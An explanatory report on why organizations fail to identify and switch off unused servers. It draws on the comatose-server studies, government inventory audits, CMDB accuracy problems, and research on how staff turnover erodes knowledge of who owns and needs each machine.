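# Why organizations fail to find and switch off unused servers

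## What an unused server is and how many there are

An unused server is a computer that still runs although nobody needs its work any more. It may be a physical machine or a virtual one that exists only as software. Switching it off takes minutes, but in the most careful counts available, roughly a quarter of the physical servers in ordinary company data centers had shown no activity for months. These servers still cost money for electricity, licences and maintenance.

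Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, attribute the failure to remove unused servers more to management practices, information flows and incentives than to technology. To remove a server safely, an organization has to know that it exists, find someone responsible for it, check that nothing still relies on it, and accept some risk of being wrong.

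### Servers, records and owners

A server is a computer that runs applications for other computers on a network. *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, an article from the American environmental group NRDC, gives database, file, mail and print servers as common examples. A data center is a building or room that houses servers along with their storage and networking equipment.

Many servers are virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system and applications but shares a physical machine, called the host, with other virtual machines. *Virtual Machine (VM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a complete software-defined stack, from simulated hardware up to the applications. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines on a host, though people in the industry often use the word for the host itself. A new virtual machine takes minutes to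 create and doesn't require new hardware to be delivered, so it is easy to forget.

Organizations keep two kinds of records that should prevent them from forgetting servers. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for operators of industrial systems, defines an asset inventory as an organized, regularly updated list of an organization's systems, hardware and software. A configuration management database (CMDB) also records who owns each component and how the components are linked. An inventory might show that a server sits in a certain rack. A good CMDB would add that the server runs the payroll application, that the finance team owns it, and that a reporting system reads from it every night. The reporting system's link to the server is a dependency, meaning that one system needs another to work.

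The owner is the person or team entitled to decide whether a server is still needed. Job descriptions do not always include that decision. NIST's entry for *system owner (or program manager)* gives two definitions. One makes the owner responsible from procurement through disposal, while the other stops at maintenance. An organization that follows the shorter definition has put nobody in charge of decommissioning the server. Decommissioning means switching a server off for good and removing its hardware, data, addresses, credentials and records.

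### How a server falls out of use

Servers often become unused because a project ends. Veeam's *Virtual Machines. Idle VMs*, documentation from a software vendor, describes virtual machines that keep running after a project or trial because nobody decommissioned them. In other cases, a team moves its application to a newer server, keeps the old one for a few weeks in case it has to go back, and never checks whether it is still needed. An engineer may also start a virtual machine for one test and leave it on, an example that ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, a page from the US government's energy efficiency program, takes from a 2010 study by the Green Grid, an industry consortium. Koomey and Taylor also found machines that would never enter service because the organization had bought so much spare capacity.

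None of these events breaks anything. A server's last user can leave without prompting the complaints that follow within an hour when a working server fails. The usual monitoring tools do not help much either because, as ENERGY STAR points out, they track availability and performance. An unused server that stays up and responds quickly therefore looks healthy.

### Lightly used servers and standby servers

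Low use is normal and differs from no use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), which models American data center electricity use for Congress, assumes that conventional servers in companies' internal data centers averaged 11% utilization in 2014 and will reach 20% in 2027. For hyperscale sites, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies run, it assumes a rise from 45% to 50%. A payroll server that works hard for two days a month has a very low annual average, but switching it off would seriously disrupt payroll. It makes more sense to move its work onto hardware shared with other work. Delforge, discussing an NRDC study with National Geographic (2014), compared the industry to an airline that flies 30% of its planes empty and fills less than 15% of the seats on the rest. This report is about the unused servers, which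 correspond to the empty planes.

Standby servers are harder to classify, because they can look exactly like unused ones. A standby server is kept to take over when another fails, and in a year without failures it does nothing. It differs from an unused server in that someone can name the event it is there for. In practice the distinction is hard to draw. ENERGY STAR also reports that IT staff like to keep spare servers running "just in case", and a spare that was useful during a migration may have no purpose three years later.

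A server is unused if no one needs it. No instrument measures need, so researchers who wanted to count unused servers had to use a proxy.

### Counting the silent ones

The early figures came largely from surveys. According to *The green grid saga* (2012), almost 80% of respondents to a seven-question online survey run by the Green Grid in December 2009 said they had unused servers, but this doesn't show how many they had. *Unused Servers Cost Businesses $25B Annually* (Burt, 2009) reported another survey, commissioned by a maker of automation software and the Alliance to Save Energy, which estimated that about one in six servers worldwide was unused. The same survey found that IT administrators knew little about how much their servers were used, which is a reason to doubt that estimate.

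Jonathan Koomey, a research fellow at Stanford, and Jon Taylor, a partner at the consultancy Anthesis, used recorded activity instead. Their data came from TSO Logic, whose software queries servers over the network and reports which ones are active. Their 2015 study covered nearly 4,000 physical servers belonging to TSO Logic's North American customers. They called a server comatose if it had delivered no information or computing services for six months or more, and they excluded machines waiting to enter service. About 30% of the servers were comatose.

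They then applied the 30 percent share to a 2012 industry count of 35 million servers worldwide, which gave about 10 million comatose machines. The same share gave 3.6 million in the United States. NRDC repeated both totals. They rest on the assumption, which nobody had tested, that one vendor's customers in North America resemble everyone else.

The second study, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), used data from 2015 and described its method in more detail. Its sample was larger, with more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines (Koomey, 2017, *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*). Every five minutes, TSO Logic's software checked for five kinds of activity: network traffic, users, processor use, memory use and socket connections, which are open links between programs on different machines. It merged the readings into fifteen-minute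 intervals and marked each interval active or inactive. A server counted as active if at least 5% of its intervals were active, idle if some but fewer than 5% were, and comatose if none were. A host with no virtual machines also counted as comatose.

| What Koomey and Taylor measured | Year of data | Comatose share |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers, all five original facilities | 2014 | about 30% |
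| Physical servers, the four that stayed in the study | 2014 | 34% |
| Physical servers, the same four a year later | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers, seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Physical servers, original five (2014) and new seven (2015) combined | both | 25% |
| Virtual machines, the four and the seven | 2015 | about 30% |

The 25% estimate for physical servers includes an adjustment. In 2015, about 20% of physical servers across all the facilities were comatose, but four facilities had just cleaned up after seeing their own numbers. Koomey and Taylor wanted an estimate for companies that had done nothing, so they used the older facilities' figures from before the clean-up. That seems reasonable, as long as the result is applied only to organizations that have not yet tried. They made no such adjustment for virtual machines, about 30% of which were comatose even without it. Many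 people had expected virtualization to solve the problem of idle hardware, but these figures suggest that it moved some of the problem into software.

The fall from 34% to 8% is the most encouraging result in either study. In about a year, four facilities that had seen which of their servers were unused removed most of them. Koomey and Taylor credit the facilities' access to this information. They may well be right, but with four facilities and no comparison group, it is hard to say how much the information contributed and how much these organizations were already inclined to cut waste, since they had bought software to find it. Some of the facilities also added servers during the year, which lowers the percentage even if no unused servers are removed. That cannot be the main explanation, because the fleets would have had to more than quadruple to produce the same fall.

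### How far to trust the figures

Koomey and Taylor's interval count does not match their six-month period. They give the number of fifteen-minute intervals in the period as 5,760 and set the threshold for an active server at 288 of them, or 5%. But 5,760 fifteen-minute intervals cover only 60 days; six months would contain about 17,500. The report does not explain the gap. The interval length may be wrong, since 5,760 intervals of 45 minutes would cover 180 days. The 5% threshold is a proportion, so the error does not affect it, but the label "comatose" is less reliable if the software looked at only 60 days. A server that runs one job each quarter could show no activity in that time and be counted as comatose.

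The report also does not state how much activity made an interval count as active. The software must have applied some cut-off, because an operating system uses a little processor time and memory even when it has nothing to do. A high cut-off would class some quiet but useful servers as comatose, while a low one would class an unused server that still receives nightly backups and virus scans as idle or even active. Neither report describes any step to exclude standby servers. A comatose share of 25% could therefore be higher or lower than the true unused share.

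The sample may not represent companies in general. Every facility was a customer of one vendor, which sells a tool for finding comatose servers. Koomey and Taylor did the 2017 work in their own time without outside funding, which removes one possible source of bias, but they could not choose who was in the data. The vendor's customers might have worse problems than most companies, or they might be unusually attentive. One of the five original facilities, with about 1,000 servers, refused to release its data for the second year. The published shares imply that only around 18% of its servers were comatose, so excluding it raises the starting figure from 30% to 34%. Koomey's summary of the study at one point describes the improvement as a fall from 30% to 8%, which compares all five facilities with the remaining four. Koomey and Taylor advise caution about precise conclusions until much larger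 samples exist.

Those larger samples have not appeared. The 2017 report set out plans for further rounds through 2018, but the last post listed on Koomey Analytics' *comatose servers* page is from April 2017. The best numbers on the subject are more than ten years old, and there appears to be no published measurement of the comatose share from 2024, 2025 or 2026.

Several newer figures measure something other than the share of servers that are unused. Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) classes 32% of cloud assets as neglected, which is close to the old 30%. But Orca, a security vendor, counts an asset as neglected if it runs an unsupported operating system or has gone more than 180 days without a security update, and many such servers are still in use. *Coach* (2025), a research paper on packing more work onto cloud hardware, draws on two weeks of records from May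 2024 for over a million virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The records show how heavily each machine was used but not what it was used for, and two quiet weeks are little evidence that a machine is unused. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reported figures from the vendor Cast AI in which average processor use fell from 10% to 8%, but low average use doesn't show how many servers are unused.

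Multiplying the old share by today's fleet doesn't give a reliable count either. The 2025 update of the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that the country had 30.9 million servers installed in 2024, and a quarter of that would be nearly 8 million. But Berkeley Lab derives its total from shipments and assumed lifetimes, without checking what any server does. Cloud companies also own much of that fleet, and their sites differ a good deal from the enterprise data centers that Koomey and Taylor studied.

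One reason for the silence may be that many operators do not collect the data. Uptime Institute's *Tools to watch and improve power use by IT are underused* (2024) found that more than half of data center operators do not track how much power their servers draw. Uptime Institute (2025) reported that the share of operators collecting server utilization data for sustainability purposes had dropped by 9.7%.

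### Five steps, any of which can fail

An unused server leaves only if the organization gets through five steps:

1. The server is on a list that somebody consults.
2. Somebody finds its owner, or another person who knows what it is for.
3. Somebody shows that it is unused, and not merely quiet or on standby.
4. A person with the authority to do so decides to switch it off.
5. Somebody carries the decision out, whether at a stroke or gradually, as in Microsoft's staged shutdowns.

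Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 servers, 200 of them unused, and each step in removing them succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Of the 200 unused servers, 160 are on the company's list. The company finds an owner for 128 of those, shows that about 102 are unused, decides to switch off 82 and removes 66. That is about 33% of the unused servers, or 0.8 to the fifth power. The other 134 would still be running, even though every department does its part four times out of five.

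Perfecting a single step has a limited effect. With a flawless inventory and the other four steps unchanged, the invented company removes 82 servers instead of 66. If it instead raises all five steps to 90%, it removes 118.

This result depends on the failures being independent, which they probably aren't. A test machine set up outside the normal process is likely to be missing from the list and also to have no owner on record. If failures are concentrated on the same machines, more of the others get through every step. In the extreme case, the same 40 servers fail at every step and the invented company removes the other 160. Real organizations presumably fall somewhere in between, and the servers left over get harder to remove with each attempt.

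The four facilities Koomey and Taylor studied did much better than 33%. Their share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8%, which means they removed between 76% and 83% of them, depending on whether they replaced the machines they took out and assuming no others became comatose. With five equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 95% of the time to achieve that. But TSO Logic's software had already found the servers and recorded which were inactive, so the first step and much of the third were done before anyone had to look for an owner.

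## Listing the servers that exist

Organizations without software like TSO Logic's usually have to start from their own records, which can omit running servers and include servers removed years ago. Omissions matter more when the aim is to find unused servers, because nobody looks for the owner of a machine they don't know about.

### How a server gets into the records

In an orderly purchase, central IT orders the server, the supplier sends a file of serial numbers, and staff load the file into the asset inventory before delivery. Someone then sticks a barcode on the machine, installs it in a rack and records its location and owner. If the organization also keeps a configuration management database (CMDB), staff or scanning software add the server's applications and dependencies to it.

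The IRS, the American tax agency, works roughly this way. Its auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), has published several detailed reports on what goes wrong. *Management Controls Should Be Strengthened to Improve Hardware Asset Inventory Reliability* (2018) found that the IRS was an average of 38 working days late updating the records for 12 of the 30 newly bought items auditors checked. Six of the 12 were servers. Some suppliers had sent their files late, and staff in the receiving offices had not told the inventory team that equipment had arrived. Staff also put some machines into service with no barcode.

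Other servers never pass through central IT. A department with its own budget may buy one, or a developer may open a cloud account on a company credit card. Neither purchase creates a record unless somebody reports it. A merger brings in many servers at once, along with another company's records, which may use different numbering and cover different equipment.

A change of contractor can cause similar trouble. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) traces the US National Archives' poor inventory to a contractor that left in 2022 without handing over complete or accurate data. The agency loaded the data without a timely process for checking it. Of more than 25,000 records, over 2,500 lacked an asset tag, the number that links a record to a physical device, and 78% listed no user. The list also included virtual machines, which an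 official said did not belong in a hardware inventory. Physical inventories and a staff survey have not fully corrected the inventory.

The IRS's transfer of its records to a new system in 2011 went much better. TIGTA's *Weaknesses in Asset Management Controls Leave Information Technology Assets Vulnerable to Loss* (2013) compared the data before and after the move and found a discrepancy of only 38 records. The IRS showed that all 38 were in the new system under different barcodes.

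### How a correct record goes wrong

A correct record becomes wrong when the server changes and nobody updates it. Staff may move the machine to another building, or reuse it for a new application while the record still shows the old one. Updating the record is extra work, and the person who would have to do it often gains nothing. In 2018, TIGTA found that the location was wrong for 146 of 232 sampled items, or 63%. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Information Technology Asset Management* also found equipment that was not where the agency's CMDB showed it.

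Inventory records easily become outdated when equipment passes from one office to another. MeriTalk (2026) reported on a TIGTA audit of laptops, phones and other equipment assigned to people who had left the IRS. Local offices sometimes failed to update the system, and depots did not always record what they received. The IRS had 1,308 items listed as unreturned in November 2025 and later located 714 of them, so more than half of the apparent losses were at least partly record-keeping problems.

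The opposite error occurs when staff remove a machine but leave its record in place, which is likely if no decommissioning procedure covers the record. TIGTA found 72 items of IRS equipment other than computers that staff had disposed of between 2008 and 2015 but kept in the inventory until 2018. Staff had certified every year, in some cases for up to ten years, that the agency still had them, which suggests that an annual check is unreliable if people can pass it by signing a form.

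Errors accumulate even when the monthly rate is small. Suppose that 2% of the correct records become wrong each month and nobody fixes them. The share still correct after *n* months is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 78% after one year and 62% after two. If the invented company with 1,000 servers started with perfect records, about 384 would be wrong after two years. The 2% is an illustrative assumption, and real rates will vary with how often an organization changes its equipment.

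Steady correction makes a large difference. If the invented company also fixed 10% of its wrong records each month, accuracy would level off at about 83%, where corrections keep pace with new errors. A single clean-up would restore accuracy to 100%, but after a year it would fall to 78% again.

### Ways of finding machines

Because the records decay, an organization needs ways to find servers without relying on them. Purchase records are the easiest place to begin. They list what the organization bought, usually with serial numbers, and can reveal a machine that nobody registered. They do not cover most virtual machines or equipment inherited in a merger, and they rarely show what happened to a server after delivery.

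A network scan sends messages to every address in a chosen range and lists the machines that reply. Unused servers normally still reply, so a scan can find forgotten machines. It misses servers that are disconnected, sit behind a firewall that blocks the scan, or have addresses outside the range. A scanner with login credentials can also read a server's serial number and installed software. Without credentials, it may get little more than an address, and a server with several addresses can appear several times.

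Some organizations install a small program on each server that regularly reports the machine's details. These reports are more detailed than a basic scan and continue if the server moves. But this method misses any server without the program, and servers set up outside the normal process are the most likely to lack it. Older or unusual operating systems may not support the program. TIGTA's *The IRS Made Some Progress Implementing Effective Protection for the Platform* (2025) found this problem with security software. Some IRS servers had no protection against malicious code because their operating systems were incompatible with the agency's product.

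For virtual machines, the best list usually comes from the virtualization or cloud platform. The platform has to keep track of the machines to run them, and a cloud provider also has to bill for them. Its list normally includes virtual machines that are switched off, which a network scan would miss. But it covers only that platform and only the accounts the organization knows about, so it would leave out an unreported account that a developer opened with a company credit card.

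Walking the floor is the surest way to find a physical machine unplugged from the network. It is slow, it can't find virtual machines, and it misses equipment in offices and cupboards that nobody thinks to visit. The IRS also lets employees confirm by email or on a website that they have an item, which avoids the walk but relies on them to check. When TIGTA followed up 38 of these confirmations in 2018, one was false. The employee had confirmed the item three times but told the auditors that he or she had never had it.

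### Reconciling the lists

Every method misses some servers, so organizations compare the results. Staff match entries using an identifier that stays with the machine, such as the serial number of a physical server or the platform's identifier for a virtual one. Names and network addresses are less reliable because people change and reuse them. A recorded server that the scan did not find may be switched off, out of the scanner's reach or removed, and someone has to find out which. A server that the scan found but nobody recorded needs a record and an owner.

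Bad identifiers make it hard to match servers to their inventory records. In 2013, TIGTA found 1,123 IRS records with filler such as "0000000" or "1234" in the serial number field. Five years later, its auditors found 12 servers without barcodes, and apparently without records, on a pallet in Memphis. After considerable research, the IRS showed that it had recorded all 12 under the manufacturer's service tags instead of their serial numbers. By then it had wrongly reported five of them as lost.

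TIGTA's *Platform Management Needs Improvement* (2021) compared the official inventory for one group of IRS servers with the list in the group's contingency plan and the results of two scanning tools. The comparison with one tool identified 41 servers that the IRS was not scanning for security weaknesses. The agency began scanning 36 live servers, found that the inventory still listed three retired ones, and was still investigating the other two. The audit also found 286 servers with no recorded location and nine test or development servers that the inventory listed as production servers.

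Entries that nobody can match to a system tend to pile up in a catch-all category. The IRS system that tracks security weaknesses had a "temporary" group for new machines and an "unknown" group for those with no assigned system. TIGTA's *Security Vulnerability Management and Configuration Compliance of a General Support System* (2024) found 185 network addresses in these groups that belonged to two known systems. Seven machines were in both groups, and the IRS said they belonged to an application it was retiring. Gaps in the records for such machines are worrying because they can easily become unused servers.

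The same audit found 69 machines that appeared in the reports of more than one system. IRS staff said this can be reasonable because some security tools work across several systems, but anyone who adds up the reports will count those machines more than once. The audit also found 99 addresses outside the range assigned to their system. The agency rejected that finding, saying it hands out addresses in blocks as needed. In January 2026, TIGTA (2024) still listed four of the audit's six recommendations as open, including those on unknown and duplicate machines.

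IRS managers told the auditors in 2024 that a new system would sort out the catch-all groups. In 2025, TIGTA reported again on the server group it had examined in 2021. It found machines in the scan results that were missing from the inventory, and others that the inventory listed as "in use" when they were retired or in storage. Managers attributed the errors to a recent move to a new inventory system. The published report blacks out the number of machines, so readers cannot tell whether the inventory had improved since 2021.

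### How accurate the records are

The older IRS audits come closest to measuring inventory accuracy. In 2013, TIGTA picked 146 items from the inventory at two sites. For 34 of them, worth about $948,000, it could not find either the item or the proper paperwork. It also picked 96 items from the floor and found that 13 were not in the inventory, although another passage of the report gives 12. The auditors blamed the inaccurate records on staff cuts after a reorganization.

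The 2018 audit reported that the IRS had verified 7,004 of its 8,072 recorded servers, or 86.8%, compared with 95.0% of its laptops. Under IRS rules, a barcode scan, a network contact, a help-desk visit or a user's confirmation during the year was enough to verify an item. The gap may be partly because a laptop normally has a user who can vouch for it. These percentages cover only machines with a record. The auditors also picked 102 items from the floor, and 17 of them seemed to have no record. Twelve of those were the servers on the Memphis pallet, and the other five made up about 5% of the sample.

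More searching did not reliably help. The IRS sets aside three months each year to find unverified equipment, and in those months in 2017 it verified 7,095 of 30,668 items. Five people in Ogden, Utah, verified 79% of their items, while six people in Lanham, Maryland, verified 8%. Officials told TIGTA that some groups did not take responsibility for their missing equipment because there were no consequences for ignoring the rules.

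These audits are better evidence of how records fail than of how often they fail. The auditors chose their samples by judgment, so the results do not apply to the whole inventory, and many of the items were laptops, printers and other equipment rather than servers. The 2021 and 2024 audits examined only particular systems. The IRS is also a single, very large agency that may not resemble an ordinary company.

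Vendor surveys are even weaker evidence. BetaNews' *Poor data quality is hindering AI adoption* reported a survey by Device42, which sells software for discovering and recording IT equipment. Only 17% of the IT leaders who answered said their CMDB was fully accurate and that they used it regularly, and 58% lacked confidence in their view of their own systems. The article gives no sample size, and nobody checked the answers against actual machines. The 17% also excludes companies that have an accurate CMDB but rarely use it.

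People in the industry often say that around 80% of CMDB projects fail, and they usually credit the figure to the analyst firm Gartner. It is hard to find an original study behind it, or a definition of failure, so the figure is best ignored until someone produces the study. Gartner's public summary of *3 Steps to Improve Your CMDB for Enhanced Service Delivery* (Williams, 2024) warns that inaccurate records can slow the response to incidents, but it gives no failure rate. *“CMDB” Is Dead*, from the rival firm Forrester, describes leaders whose efforts are failing, often after three or four attempts, but it gives no rate either.

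Forrester is more useful on the causes. The analyst argues that companies fill their CMDBs with technical detail from discovery tools, which soon goes stale. Engineers ignore it because they can log in to a server and see its current settings. A CMDB could help most by recording who owns the server's work and which part of the business relies on it, since engineers can't learn this by logging in. Someone looking for unused servers needs the same information. The analyst blames poor data management, because the people who built most CMDBs were experts in IT processes and not in keeping data accurate.

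### Sun Life's three-month audit

An organization can make progress with imperfect data. *Decommissioning as a Discipline* (Heslin, 2014) describes how the insurer Sun Life Financial took back the management of its data centers from an outside firm in 2011 and found that 40% of its servers were doing nothing. Rocco Alonzi, who was responsible for data center governance there, then arranged a three-month "book-to-floor" audit, in which someone walks the data center and compares the machines with the asset database. Alonzi says in one passage that a couple of university students did the work under his group's supervision and in another that a contractor did, so both may have taken part.

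The audit identified servers that were on the floor but not in the database. Alonzi's team then cross-referenced the results with the company's applications. He put the accuracy of the data at about 80%, though he does not explain how he measured it. The team still did not know what many machines were for, so it had to bring service providers and network and storage staff onto the floor, point at a cabinet and ask what the servers in it were doing.

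Sun Life also asked its support groups to match each of their services to the hardware it ran on. The audit and this matching led the company to switch off about 400 servers. Heslin also reports that Sun Life removed 387 servers in 2012, presumably mostly the same machines.

The audit alone doesn't explain the 400, because the support groups supplied much of the knowledge about what the servers did. The figures also come from the company itself, which was a finalist in an Uptime Institute contest for removing servers. Still, the example suggests that a list with many errors can be good enough to start with, as long as somebody follows up the doubtful entries in person.

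### Estimating what both lists miss

Comparing two lists also gives an estimate of how many servers are on neither. Suppose that the invented company has 1,000 servers but doesn't know the total. Its CMDB contains 880 of them, a network scan finds 900, and 800 are in both, so the company can see 980 different machines.

The scan found 900 servers, including 800 of the 880 in the CMDB, or about 91%. If it found the same share of all the company's servers, the company would have 880 × 900 / 800 = 990. The scan and the CMDB together list 980, which leaves 10 servers on neither list. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

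| Invented company | In the CMDB | Not in the CMDB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the scan | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Missed by the scan | 80 | 20 (estimate: 10) | 100 (estimate: 90) |
| Total | 880 | 120 (estimate: 110) | 1,000 (estimate: 990) |

The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the scan is as likely to find servers missing from the CMDB as servers listed in it. In the invented company, the scan found 91% of the servers in the CMDB but only 83% of the others. A similar gap is likely in practice, because a team that sets up a test server without telling central IT may also put it on a separate network that the scanner can't reach.

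In 2018, TIGTA's auditors found a server that the IRS had reported lost. It was plugged in and working in the room listed in its record. The agency's scanning tool had not detected it, perhaps because of a faulty network connection.

An error of only 10 in 1,000 leads the invented company to expect half as many hidden servers as it really has. Unused servers are also likely to be overrepresented among hidden servers. In the five-step example, they make up a fifth of all the company's servers (200 of 1,000) but a third of those missing from its CMDB (40 of 120).

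Bad data can raise the estimate instead. If staff failed to match 40 of the 800 shared servers, as the IRS failed to match the servers in Memphis, the overlap would fall to 760 and the estimate would rise to about 1,042. Records of machines that are gone also inflate it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and produce a believable total by accident, so the company should remove duplicates and outdated records before calculating.

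A third check helps most if it tends to miss different servers from the first two. The company could list every machine in randomly chosen racks, and use the virtualization platform's own list for virtual machines. If it checked 100 servers this way and found two that were on neither of the first two lists, that would suggest about 20 hidden servers in all, though with a sample that small it could easily have found none or four.

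## Finding someone who knows what a server is for

Even with a perfect list, the invented company, like Sun Life, would have machines that nobody in the room could explain. Asking around works only while somebody still knows what a server is for, and that person often has no power to switch it off.

### Four roles behind the word "owner"

The word "owner" covers at least four roles. Somebody runs the server, patching it and restarting it when it fails. Somebody uses its output, somebody pays for it, and somebody has the authority to have it switched off. In a small firm, one person may fill all four roles. Suppose a server at the invented company produces a weekly sales report. The infrastructure team runs the server, regional sales managers read the report, marketing pays because it ordered the server six years ago, and the head of sales operations can have it switched off.

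The infrastructure team can confirm that the server produces a report every Monday, but doesn't know whether anyone reads it. A regional manager may have stopped reading it in the spring without knowing whether her colleagues did too. Marketing sees the server only as part of a monthly charge. The head of sales operations could settle whether the report is still needed, but may never have heard of the server. An email to "the owner" could reach any of them and get a truthful answer that doesn't establish whether the server is still needed.

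Some records list these roles separately. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions CMDB fields for who owns, manages and supports a component, but none for who uses its output. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook handles the ownership of code, databases and virtual machines. In that paper, the owner can vary with the purpose, so one group reviews changes to a program and another responds when it fails.

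### How an organization loses each role

When an engineer who runs a server resigns, her team normally gives the job to someone else, because someone has to be on call if the server fails at night. Nobody has to replace a person who only read a report the server produces, so the loss of a user is the easiest to miss.

CIO's *Are comatose servers your next big IT headache?* (2015) describes a typical but hypothetical case. An executive champions a project in 2005, and the IT team sets up servers for it. Ten years later, the executive is long gone, and the people who built the servers have joined other teams or left the company. According to Mission Critical, a trade magazine for data center operators, neither new nor long-serving staff know what to do with the machines in such situations, and nobody touches them for fear of causing an outage.

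A reorganization can leave no one with authority over a server, even if all the staff stay. If the invented company splits sales operations between two regions, each new head may assume that the other took over the server. Finance may also change its cost centres (the codes it charges spending to) and leave the server's cost in a general IT budget. In a merger, the buyer's managers gain authority over machines they have never seen, often just as the acquired company's IT staff, who know those machines, are losing their jobs.

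Outsourcing separates the roles by design. A contractor's staff run the servers and learn what they do, while the users and the authority stay with the customer. When the contract ends, the staff take that knowledge with them, as the National Archives found in 2022. CIO also describes the reverse case, in which a business department gives a workload to an outside firm without telling IT, so IT's own server keeps running unused.

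Customers can lose track of which contractor staff still work for them. The IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in April 2023, but the contracts of about 10% of them had ended, according to figures from TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024) reported by the Washington Times (2024). The payer can also be hard to trace. TIGTA's *Annual Assessment of the IRS’s Information Technology Program for Fiscal Year 2024* found that the IRS could not locate all the contracts for its cloud applications or work out their total value.

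Managers often lose the authority to retire a server and the knowledge of what it does at different times. The authority passes to someone else on a fixed date, when a manager leaves the post or a new organization chart takes effect, but the manager keeps the knowledge and forgets it gradually. For a while after a head of sales operations moves to another department, the company could still arrange a meeting with the new head, who can retire the server but doesn't know what it does. A few years later, the old head may have forgotten or left the company.

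Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, shows how quickly a team can lose knowledge when a colleague leaves or is absent. He interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and classified 41 cases of such loss. In some cases the colleague had only changed teams, but the loss was as complete as if they had left the company. One developer asked a colleague about software the colleague had built and was told, "I don't remember at all." Another said people contacted someone who had been gone for a while only when they had no choice.

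Organizations can lose knowledge even when nobody leaves. At one of the companies, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours of work a month. The developers kept the project but forgot things they had never written down. The operators of a server that needs attention once a year are in much the same position.

### What turnover destroys and what documents can replace

Organizational forgetting is the loss of knowledge that an organization once had, including knowledge of who knows what. Psychologists call a group's shared system for storing and finding knowledge its transactive memory. If one colleague remembers the payroll servers and another remembers the sales servers, neither has to remember both, as long as each knows whom to ask.

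Daniel Wegner, the psychologist who developed the idea, compared such groups to networks of computers. Their members have to keep a mental directory of who knows what, decide who will remember each new item, and plan how to find it again. A CMDB with good owner fields is a written version of that directory. When somebody leaves, changing the name in the CMDB corrects the directory, but their colleagues also have to find someone else to hold the knowledge.

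Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested the value of this shared memory by teaching people to assemble a radio. They trained some participants in groups and others individually. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, with those trained together keeping the same partners. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers concluded from videotapes that the main reason was a better sense of who knew what. Lewis and Herndon (2011) reviewed later work and found that laboratory and field studies consistently linked stronger transactive memory with better group performance.

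The effect of turnover depends on how a group communicates. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, gave two problem-solving tasks to 109 four-person groups recruited through a university. In some groups everyone could talk to everyone, while in others all messages went through one central member. Some groups kept the same members, and others had one replaced. When everyone could talk to everyone, groups that kept their members developed stronger transactive memory and performed better than groups with a replacement. The centralized groups did better with a replacement than without one, apparently because a newcomer could see at once how the group worked.

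The same paper summarizes an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2007), in which groups with one new member did worse than both unchanged groups and entirely new ones. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer offered and expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role. Something similar could happen when a new administrator inherits 50 servers and colleagues assume the administrator knows what the previous one knew about them.

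These experiments weakly support having one central contact for questions about servers. The groups were small, most participants were students, the 2018 tasks rewarded new ideas, and none of the experiments required participants to remember why a machine was bought years earlier.

Documents can replace some of the knowledge people take with them when they leave. In Robillard's interviews, one software architect said the team had no problem if a document explained a feature. But most participants who discussed documents described obstacles. The documents were missing, out of date or spread over spreadsheets, text files and recordings that nobody could play. One developer needed the expert just to find the documentation. In another case, someone deleted a leaver's files, including the recordings.

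*Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research center, found a similar problem. Six of its ten participants said that the center lost knowledge of past failures as developers joined and left. Written records were scattered across several platforms, and senior engineers were too busy to write more. Both studies are too small to show how common the problem is, but they found similar reasons why documentation fails.

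Developers repairing a program need details and habits that are hard to write down. Someone deciding whether to keep a server needs simpler facts, most of which fit in a few lines: what the server was for, who asked for it, who used it, and what event would make it unnecessary. Documents should therefore work better for this purpose than for the one Robillard studied. Even so, a 2020 note on why the company set up the sales report can't show that the last reader stopped reading it in the spring.

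### How long a named owner lasts

Suppose that each of the invented company's 1,000 servers has one named owner today, that 15% of the owners leave each year, and that nobody updates the names. After five years, about 444 servers (1,000 × 0.85⁵) would have a named owner who still works at the company. If another 10% of the owners change jobs internally each year, only about 237 servers (1,000 × 0.75⁵) would have a named owner who still does the job that went with the server.

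| Years since the company named the owner | Still employed | Still in the same job | Record is current if 80% of handovers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 86% |
| 5 | 44% | 24% | 77% |
| 10 | 20% | 6% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the company records a successor for 80% of the owners who leave or move. It then loses track of only 5% of its owners each year, and after five years 774 servers still have a current owner on record. But 537 of those owners inherited the server, and although they have authority over it, some of them will know little more about it than its address.

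These rates are illustrative, and real ones can be far worse. TIGTA (2026) counted 31,273 people who left the IRS or accepted an offer to leave between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. FedScoop, a government technology site, reported that 29% of the agency's IT staff left and another 13% were reassigned against their will. That leaves 58% in place after one year. The invented company would take nearly two years to fall to that level. TIGTA did not report how many of these people were responsible for servers.

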